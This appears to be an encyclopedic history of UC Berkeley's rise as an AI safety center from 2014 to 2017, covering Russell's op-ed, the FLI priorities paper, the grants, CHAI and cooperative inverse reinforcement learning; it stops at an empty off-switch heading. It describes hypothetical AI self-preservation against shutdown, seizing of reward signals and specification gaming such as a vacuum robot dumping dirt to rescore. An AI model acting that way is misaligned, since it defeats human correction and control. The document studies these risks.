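# How UC Berkeley became a hub for AI safety research, 2014 to 2017

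## Stuart Russell's turn to AI risk and the 2014 op-ed

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems more capable than people. In early 2014, almost no computer science department worked on long-term AI safety. By the end of 2017, the University of California, Berkeley had a funded center for AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), and a large general AI laboratory that shared faculty with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older independent nonprofit, was two blocks from campus. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor since the 1980s, led CHAI. In April 2014, he had co-signed an opinion piece warning that success in AI might be the last event in human history.

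Russell, born in England in 1962, studied physics at Oxford and took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. His early research concerned rational decision-making, in particular the problem that a perfectly rational agent would have to compare every possible future before acting, which no computer can do. He was best known in the field for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google. It came out in 1995 and became the standard textbook. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, it reached 1,200 universities and was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. Russell's standing made it hard for colleagues to dismiss his warnings that AI could be dangerous as uninformed.

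In the textbook's account, designers build an AI system to maximize a quantity called its objective, or utility function. Value alignment means making that objective match what people actually want. If the objective omits some of the things that the system's actions affect, a strong optimizer will wreck any of them whenever doing so raises its score even slightly. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Russell wrote that the best policy often drives the omitted values to extremes. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he gave the example of a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. The "values" need not be a single list for all humanity, and Russell later told Noema that nobody he knew in alignment research believed in such a list.

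Little work on AI risk was under way in early 2014. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, spoke with Russell that February, two months before the op-ed. According to its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a panel of the field's main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had looked at the risks some years earlier and decided that the technology was too far off to matter yet. The US Air Force had a program on testing autonomous systems, probably for its next generation of craft and weapons. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Russell already advised, was trying to turn abstract theorizing into technical inquiry but had barely begun. None of the four organizations the op-ed would name was a computer science department. They were CSER and three nonprofit institutes: MIRI, the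 Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded that year.

Russell gave GiveWell several reasons for his colleagues' lack of interest. The subject seemed like science fiction, talk of risk sounded like an attack on the field, and people had more immediate problems to work on. But the obstacle he stressed was the lack of a technical framework for the research. He suggested taking about a dozen researchers away for a week or two to develop one, then allowing a few years for the first results. He thought government science funders were unlikely to fund the work before then, but might afterward.

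### How sudden was the turn?

Russell had long worried about AI, but for years only mildly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traced the worry to *Small World*, a campus novel by David Lodge in which a young critic asks a panel of famous theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. None of them has an answer. Russell thought the leaders of AI would be equally unable to answer "What if you succeed?", and he and Norvig closed their textbook with a section on that question. By his own description, the section allowed for good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion. The version he later put on his slides ends, "Something to think about, anyway." Air Mail's *The View from Here* describes Russell as having called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, which is fair but makes his early position sound firmer than it was. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called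 "The Big Picture", and he told GiveWell that it left him thinking most of the field did not care about long-term effects.

The third edition of the field's main textbook, published in 2010, four years before the op-ed, went further, giving three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. The core passage, quoted on MIRI's page about the book, describes three risks. A system might misjudge the state of the world, like a missile defense system that launches a counterattack when there has been no attack. Its learning might lead to behavior its designers did not intend. Or its designers might give it the wrong utility function, which is the value alignment problem. For a machine told to minimize human suffering, the best outcome would be a world with no humans, because humans always find a way to suffer.

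Russell wrote in 2019 that by 2013 he was convinced that AI risk was possibly the most important issue facing humanity. Records from the time are consistent with his recollection. He organized a panel on the effects of AI at the field's big international conference in 2013, and by February 2014 he was on CSER's advisory board. By his own account, he first tried his ideas in public in November 2013, on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, immortality and a visit from a superior alien civilization, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest.

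Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) tells a better-known story, in which the turning point came on the Paris Metro in 2014. Russell was in the city on sabbatical and had joined a choir as a tenor. He was riding to rehearsal, learning his part in Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* through headphones, when it struck him that "the aggregate quality of human experience" was what mattered, and therefore the purpose of AI.

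The story rests only on Russell's recollection years later, and its date is uncertain. *AI and Uncertainty*, from a 2022 interview, gives the date as "one winter evening in 2014". De Quetteville's *Will AI rule the world?*, published no later than 2021, says "nearly 10 years ago", which taken literally means about 2012. Early 2014 fits best. Quanta Magazine places the Metro ride some months before the conversation in which Russell worked out what to do with the thought, and he was already describing the result in March 2015, so December 2014 is too late.

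If the Metro ride took place in early 2014, Russell had already presented his worry about AI in Dulwich, so the worry did not come from the ride. Half of his answer to it came to him on the ride, and the other half came from his own work in the 1990s.

In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI systems, the machine receives a reward and looks for the behavior that earns the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behavior and infers the reward that the behavior is meant to maximize. Russell set out the idea in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng, and they published algorithms for it in 2000. His usual example is a household robot that watches its owner grind beans, heat milk and look happier afterwards, and infers that the owner values coffee in the morning. In a piece for the online magazine Edge, he added that the robot learns what its owner wants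 and acts on that, without coming to want coffee itself. The inference is harder than this example suggests. Any behavior is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything, so observation cannot determine the reward without further assumptions. Russell also acknowledges in his slides that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

Russell told Quanta Magazine that he connected the two ideas a few months after the Metro ride, while talking with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry. If machines should serve human experience but don't know what people prefer, they could use inverse reinforcement learning to find out. GiveWell's notes give this account some support. According to the notes, Russell said in February 2014 that nobody knew how to write down a safe utility function, that instilling one through reward had the same defect,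 and that the only available model was raising children. The notes don't mention inverse reinforcement learning, yet it was the first technique he named thirteen months later when Quanta asked how a machine could learn human values. Because other people summarized his remarks, the omission proves little.

### Two printings of one article

The op-ed was prompted by the film *Transcendence*, which opened in the United States in April 2014. In the film, anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp, whose mind then keeps running in a computer and threatens to take over the world. Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask him about it. He hadn't seen it, so when he landed in Boston he took a taxi to the nearest cinema showing it, where he shrank down in his seat when the professor was shot.

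On April 19, 2014 the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Russell. Russell's three co-authors were physicists, Hawking at Cambridge and Tegmark and Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On May 1 Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) ran nearly the same text in the British newspaper The Independent, under a headline that began with Hawking's name. The new version changed "debuts this weekend" to "playing in cinemas" in its description of the film. It also stopped calling the four institutes "small" and cut the phrase "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" from its final appeal to everyone. Wei reproduced the Huffington Post ending in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

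Hawking's name gave the op-ed most of its appeal, but two of its most memorable lines came from Russell's talk in Dulwich. The first was that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The second was that if a superior alien civilization wrote to say it would arrive in a few decades, we would not answer that we'd leave the lights on, yet that is roughly how we are treating AI.

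### What the op-ed argued

The Independent's text first discusses autonomous weapons and lost jobs, the nearer-term problems. It then makes the long-term case in a few sentences, based on four premises.

1. No physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
2. A machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design again and again.
3. In the long run the effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.
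4. Little serious research on this is under way outside a few nonprofits.

Only the first claim in the op-ed comes with anything like an argument. Brains are made of particles, and nothing in physics makes the brain's arrangement the best one. Few scientists would dispute that, but it shows only that machines more capable than the brain are possible, not when or whether anyone will build them. For its other claims, the op-ed cites recent progress, such as self-driving cars and a computer that won at *Jeopardy!*, which is evidence that the field is moving quickly but not of where it will lead.

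The op-ed bases its second premise on a point the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. The textbook quotes his argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all such activities beats them at designing machines. This accounts for one better machine. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one about as easy or easier, and the op-ed gives no reason to expect that.

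The op-ed's argument depends most on its third premise, which it asserts without support. It imagines AI outsmarting financial markets and out-manipulating human leaders but doesn't explain why a machine that people had built would do something they didn't want. Russell's textbook already gave an explanation, in its example of a machine that ends suffering by killing everyone. Perhaps there was no room for it in a short piece about a film. Still, a skeptic who read only the op-ed could reasonably have concluded that it was about machines turning malicious.

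The fourth premise also comes without evidence beyond the list of institutes, though what Russell had told GiveWell in February supports it. Moss (2014), writing on a Cambridge University site, pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark was a founder of FLI. Their claim that the field was too small could still be true, but they were among the few people in it and so were not neutral.

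### The objections and Russell's replies

*Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reports a Cambridge lecture in which Russell called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". He had also drafted FLI's open letter on research priorities in January 2015. By then he kept hearing the same objections, and his 2016 slide deck, *AI: The Story So Far*, lists them with an answer to each.

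Russell answered people who said that it would never happen with a story from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can dismiss an idea just before someone thinks of a way to make it work. It doesn't show how often this happens, since nobody collects the cases in which the expert was right.

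Others said it was too soon to worry. Russell asked when we should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit in 2066, and when we should have started on climate change. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a distant danger is no danger, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that research done now would help, because with an asteroid we know what is coming and when. Russell answered that doubt better in his earlier slides, where he argued that standards and concepts take years to develop, regulation takes even longer, and commercial and military momentum grows in the meantime.

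One objection was that fearing superintelligent AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that it is as if we were spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. His comparison depends on people actually working toward such AI. That premise was well supported, since making machines more intelligent was the field's declared aim and companies were investing heavily in it.

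Russell also argued that people could not count on being able to switch off a superintelligent machine. His slide on the off-switch reads, "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." He reasoned that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to protect itself even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. This applies only to a machine that knows it has a switch and can do something about it. The best-known learning system of the time, a program that taught itself to play Atari games, could do neither because, as Russell told Quanta Magazine, it could act only inside the game. His remedy for more capable machines was to leave them uncertain about what people want, and CHAI's first papers supplied the mathematics.

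In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked readers to imagine swarms of cheap killer drones, run either by teenagers or by an AI. He said the harm would be the same, so we should control the hardware that acts on the world. He considered talk of dangerous algorithms a distraction. Russell's slides contain a counterargument, which is that an internet connection is enough to do great damage, since "humans do it with words". Lanier's point holds for drones but not for a system that gets its way by persuading people, because those people then act on the world in place of the hardware.

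### Etzioni's survey

The sharpest public exchange came in September 2016, when Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in MIT Technology Review that few real experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He was answering Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the case for long-term risk from AI at length and cited surveys of researchers. Etzioni had done his own survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that in March 2016 the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

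Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5 percent of the fellows gave answers that implied no foreseeable threat.

Russell was one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years." He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), objecting that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or worse for humanity. Dafoe and Russell said the two surveys agreed on dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take over 25 years to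 reach even odds of human-level AI. Bostrom's argument had never depended on human-level AI being close, and they added that by Etzioni's logic, we should ignore climate change too.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. Asking people when they expect superintelligence doesn't measure how worried they are, as Russell's own answer shows. But Dafoe and Russell don't say how many of the hundred replied to Bostrom. They also say Etzioni's headline could as well have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is "inevitable", which is too strong because those experts had picked a date range in answer to a question that began with "when".

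In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized only for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and still held that claims about AI risk need data. He had asked the fellows a single question, and it did not cover whether research on the risk should start now, as the op-ed had urged.

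## The 2015 research priorities document

From January 2 to 5, 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference for 79 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, a larger and shorter version of the researchers' retreat Russell had suggested to GiveWell. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for the whole conference. Russell sat on the organizing committee with Norvig, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and both chairs of the AAAI panel that had looked at long-term risks in 2008 and 2009. FLI kept journalists out and, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did not make the conference public until it was over.

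The program, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gave half a day each to economics, how and when people might build human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. Russell gave the opening talk on the long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind, and four people from MIRI appear in the group photograph. The participant list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes Russell and two Berkeley doctoral students: Nick Hay, whom Russell supervised, and Paul Christiano, who worked on theoretical computer science.

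Work on the research priorities document began before the conference, although FLI counts the document among the conference's results. The bibliography of the January draft, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), lists a website accessed on November 27, 2014. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who had previously worked at Google, wrote the draft. At least 17 other people commented on it, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director.

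The Future of Life Institute published an open letter with the document attached. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and pointed to the document for examples. According to the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, over 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in neural networks.

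The letter was easy to sign because it mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The signatures show that by early 2015 a prominent AI researcher could publicly support this kind of research without embarrassment, but not that thousands of researchers shared Russell's worry. Etzioni, for example, signed it the year before he argued that few experts saw AI as a threat. The two positions were consistent, since he and Daniel Weld had written in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe.

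### Four questions about a system

The AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the finished paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) on December 31, 2015. The half on short-term research begins with economics: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, what policies might help the people who lose them, and whether GDP per person will still be a useful measure. It then covers law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

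The rest of the short-term half covers computer science under four headings. The document explains three of them, each with a question an engineer might ask.

- Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do things nobody wants. ("Did I build the right system?")
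- Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorized people.
- Control is keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

The distinction between verification and validity matters most for later work at Berkeley. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what anyone wanted.

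Russell and colleagues illustrated a mistaken requirement ψ with an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A designer asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans the room once and stops scores 100 points. A robot that dumps its load on the carpet and collects it again scores another 100 each time, so after ten rounds it has 1,000 points, and the floor has been dirty for much of the day. It has met the requirement better than the robot that cleaned once. Checking the software against the requirement would not reveal the problem, because the requirement itself is wrong.

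The document proposes scoring the robot on how clean the floor is. This stops it from dumping dirt to clean up again, but only because someone noticed the problem, and the new requirement can have flaws of its own. For example, a robot scored on clean floors has a reason to keep children out of the room. The difficulty of choosing the right requirement is an example of the value alignment problem. The document acknowledges that proof can't rule out such flaws, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check a requirement against.

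### What the long-term half borrowed

The long-term half covers systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It uses the same four headings as the short-term half, and so presents the dangers of superhuman AI as harder versions of problems that engineers already had. This works well for validity, where the vacuum cleaner and Russell's cat-cooking robot fail in the same way. It works less well for control, which in the short-term half mainly means switching between a car driving itself and its driver taking over. The long-term problem is how to stop a machine that has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, which was not a problem with cars in 2015.

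Many of the long-term problems in the document came from MIRI. Its discussion of verification included systems that modify or replace themselves. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal logic, that the action is safe, and it could build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the AI must show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. That requires proving that the logic they share is sound, and therefore consistent, because an inconsistent logic can prove any action safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The AI therefore can't use this direct approach to approve a successor as capable as itself. The document cited a MIRI report on this obstacle and stated that it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome it.

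Another MIRI report, cited under validity, is about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. The trillionth digit of pi is fixed, yet someone who hasn't calculated it can reasonably give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs, which real machines don't have time to do.

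In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" used the term "corrigible", which came from a 2015 workshop paper by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. A corrigible system doesn't resist when people correct it, repurpose it or switch it off. Russell and his colleagues suggested that researchers might design utility functions that remove a system's usual incentive to avoid being switched off. In the section on security, they considered keeping a system inside a "container" as a fallback when nobody trusts its objective.

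"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cited Russell's early papers on inverse reinforcement learning as the main proposal for giving AI systems the right objective. The paper expressed doubt that anyone could write human values down. It argued that even a utility function covering a single body of law was far beyond the methods of the time, and would work badly anyway because lawmakers rely on people to apply the law flexibly. Training by reward was also a problem, because a capable enough system may seize control of the reward signal.

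Six of the paper's 85 numbered references are MIRI technical reports, and a seventh is the corrigibility paper. All seven are cited in the long-term half. The number is small, but it was unusual for a paper in the AAAI's magazine to treat an independent nonprofit's unpublished reports as a source of open problems. The paper does not endorse MIRI's solutions, and states that new work could "extend or critique" MIRI's approaches.

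The published text differs from the January draft in only a few important places. Inverse reinforcement learning is now described as assuming that the person being observed is "rational or nearly rational" rather than "a reinforcement learner", which is slightly closer to how real people behave but still overstates their rationality. The published version also adds a question about whether autonomous weapons would appeal to oppressors and terrorists, and omits some of the draft's references on machine ethics. The largest change is a new defense against a criticism that the draft doesn't mention.

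### Insurance, and the charge of being "anti-AI"

In the document's long-term half, Russell and colleagues had to justify working now on machines that might never exist. They argued that the chance of success in building them need not be high, "merely non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies a modest amount of home insurance. To show that the chance was not negligible, they again cited Rutherford's "moonshine", along with an Astronomer Royal who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, but adding a second anecdote did not make the odds any clearer.

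The insurance argument is stronger than its evidence, but it is incomplete. Let p be the chance that superhuman AI arrives and causes a disaster if nobody prepares, L the loss from that disaster, and r the fraction of the risk that research removes. Research is then worth its cost, C, if r × p × L is greater than C. If p is 1 percent and L is $100 trillion, which is more than the world produced in 2015, a $7 million research program would pay for itself by removing seven millionths of the risk.

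That test would be easy to pass if r were known to be above zero. But home insurance pays out whenever the house burns down, while research is more like a fire extinguisher of untested design. If nobody yet knows what a superhuman system will look like, r could be zero however large the loss, and it could even be negative if the research provoked bad regulation. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now Coefficient Giving, raised both possibilities in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It considered useless research the biggest risk, and expected the work on balance to make bad regulation less likely. The argument therefore justifies modest spending only if someone can name research that has a real chance of helping, so its strength depends on the list of problems that follows it.

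The authors responded to a charge that their agenda, and the concerns behind it, were "anti-AI". They didn't say who had made it. They replied that AI's growing capabilities would plainly give it more influence over society, that AI researchers had a duty to make that influence beneficial, and that they believed this was possible. Their reply shows that someone can want AI to succeed and still worry about it, but it doesn't address a colleague's fear that even well-meant talk of danger would reduce the field's funding or freedom. The paper itself was perhaps the best answer to that fear, because most of it reads like an ordinary list of engineering problems.

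### The 2015 grants

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had spoken at the conference. On January 15, 2015, ten days after it ended, FLI announced that he would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said in the press release, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted in part. The letter the researchers had signed never used the word "safety", and Musk read more into it than it said. The field got its first large grant program partly because of that reading.

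FLI opened the competition on January 22 and published the priorities document alongside its call for proposals. About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. On July 1, FLI named 37 winners. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million that FLI had set aside from Musk's gift for this round.

The Future of Life Institute's pages give different totals for the grants. *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives about $7 million, the annual report gives $7.1 million, and a later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 sums listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1 million is close to what the two donors made available, so it may be the budget rather than the amount awarded.

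Five of the 37 grants went to people at Berkeley institutions, on or off campus.

| Recipient | Institution | Project | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 |
| Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills | Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community | $111,757 |
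| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI | $49,310 |

Together they received about $804,000, or 12 percent of the listed total. Russell's was the largest of the 32 project grants, but the round did not favor Berkeley overall. Stanford researchers also won five grants, worth about $770,000, almost twice what the University of California, Berkeley received. The biggest award, $1.5 million, paid for a policy research center shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

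Russell's proposal addressed the weakest point of inverse reinforcement learning. A machine that infers what people want from their behavior must account for the limits on what they can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* gives the example that our failure so far to cure cancer isn't evidence that we don't care about it. Russell planned a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of the method, a version of which became one of CHAI's first results. Christiano proposed to shape a system's behavior by predicting what a human operator would have done if asked. Fallenstein proposed to build better toy models of corrigible agents, and cited the priorities document, which had cited MIRI's work on corrigibility.

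The circle was small in other ways too. Russell advised FLI, co-wrote the document that guided applicants, and won the largest project grant. Dewey, another co-author, helped run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to GiveWell by the time of the awards. FLI used outside expert reviewers. Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's ties to applicants and judged that the panel had favored neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. The awards may have been fair, but given these ties, they are weak evidence that people outside the circle independently thought Berkeley's work was the best.

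The sums were also small for a university. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects a year and a half after they began, it found that many had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. At that cost, Russell's grant, spread over three years, would have paid for fewer than two students. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The priorities document may have contributed to this, since it mentions neural networks only once, in a sentence about verifying them.

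FLI reported that the grants led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees organized or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy had grown more concerned that some researchers would describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety, in which case the number of papers would overstate the grants' effect. It gave more weight to an effect on the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of computer science. A program director there contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Government interest came sooner than Russell had expected in 2014.

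## The founding of CHAI in 2016 and its first research

Berkeley announced CHAI on August 29, 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Russell's grant from FLI was far too small to pay for a research center, and most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave CHAI $5,555,550 over five years, about sixteen times what FLI had given Russell. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, this was Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the field up to then.

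Russell led the center. The other Berkeley investigators were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell also joined, as did Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan. Besides inverse reinforcement learning, their possible research topics included objectives that depend on vague terms such as "health" and "death", the structure of human values given that people are inconsistent, and trade-offs between different people's values.

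Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. The Leverhulme money came to only $150,000 a year over ten years, and Russell had already committed most of the total or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. So without the grant there would probably have been no center in 2016, though Russell would have kept working on the problem with a few students. This account is Open Philanthropy's own, but Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication.

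Open Philanthropy supported the center more to build the field than to get any particular result. It expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, to free up time for those already working on it, and to secure the subject's place within machine learning. It also knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on these risks. Its impression was that successful efforts to build new fields have very often included new academic centers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because successes alone don't show how many centers failed to start a field.

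### The forecast

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so to reach $2 million the center would have to find other money or spend the grant early.

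The forecast probably came true, or nearly did. On reputation, Dewey, who by then worked for the funder, Open Philanthropy, wrote in its suggestions for donors at the end of 2017 that "Inverse Reward Design," a CHAI paper, had earned an oral presentation at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received better. CHAI researchers had also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral program in AI mentioned safety as a possible focus. Dewey's praise was not independent, because he had written the priorities document with Russell, but the conference chose its own papers.

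The evidence on spending is weaker. An outside estimate from late 2018, based on the center's own accounts, put its 2019 budget at around $3 million. That is above the threshold, but it is a budget, not actual spending, and it covers a year that began a few months after the deadline. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a verdict. According to *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, by March 2022 its staff had scored 743 of the 1,345 forecasts that were ready to be scored, and were leaving many overdue ones until the relevant grant came up for renewal.

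### A robot that doesn't know its objective

In his 2016 slides, Russell gave the idea behind the center in three steps.

1. The robot's only objective is to realize human values as fully as possible.
2. The robot is initially uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behavior is the best source of information about them.

The second step was the unusual one, because AI researchers had studied uncertainty about the world since the early 1980s but had largely ignored uncertainty about objectives. They had a respectable reason, since a robot that can never learn more about its objective may as well average over the possibilities. An action with a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10 is then worth 2. Uncertainty starts to matter once the robot can learn from people, because then it has a reason to ask before acting.

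In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, Russell applied the same idea to the problem, raised in the priorities document, that a capable system might seize control of its own reward signal. If the signal is only evidence from a person about the true reward, a robot that seizes it gains nothing and loses the evidence. He planned for the center to define a formal problem, assume a robot that solves it arbitrarily well, prove that a human is better off with the robot than without it, and then gradually make the assumptions more realistic.

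The center's first formal problem predated its launch. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the three steps into a game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student, wrote the paper with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. When the center launched, Russell said that work "funded previously by FLI" was already leading to surprising ideas (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*), so FLI deserves some of the credit for this result.

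The players are a human and a robot. Before the game starts, a number θ (theta) that describes what the human wants is drawn at random. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In every round, both players see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore does best by working out θ, and the human does best by helping it, although neither has teaching or learning as a goal.

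Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the heat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a simpler example with office supplies. The human makes two items in total, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

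Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A human who wants to teach the robot makes one of each instead. The robot concludes that the human has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.04 on the first choice and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

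Researchers are still studying how much a robot can learn from people who aren't trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that seeing a human take the best action for their true goal can't make a robot certain of that goal if the action is also best for some other goal, however rational the human is. For example, a robot might start out considering two goals equally likely. If the action it sees is the only best one for the true goal, but ties for best with one other action for the rival goal, the robot will be only two-thirds sure of the true goal.

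Games in which several players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this game only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game can therefore be reduced to a problem for a single decision-maker, which is exponentially easier but often still hard. Their best solution assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on their strategies beforehand, which real people and robots have not done. The game also has only one human, so it leaves out conflicts between people.

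### The off-switch game

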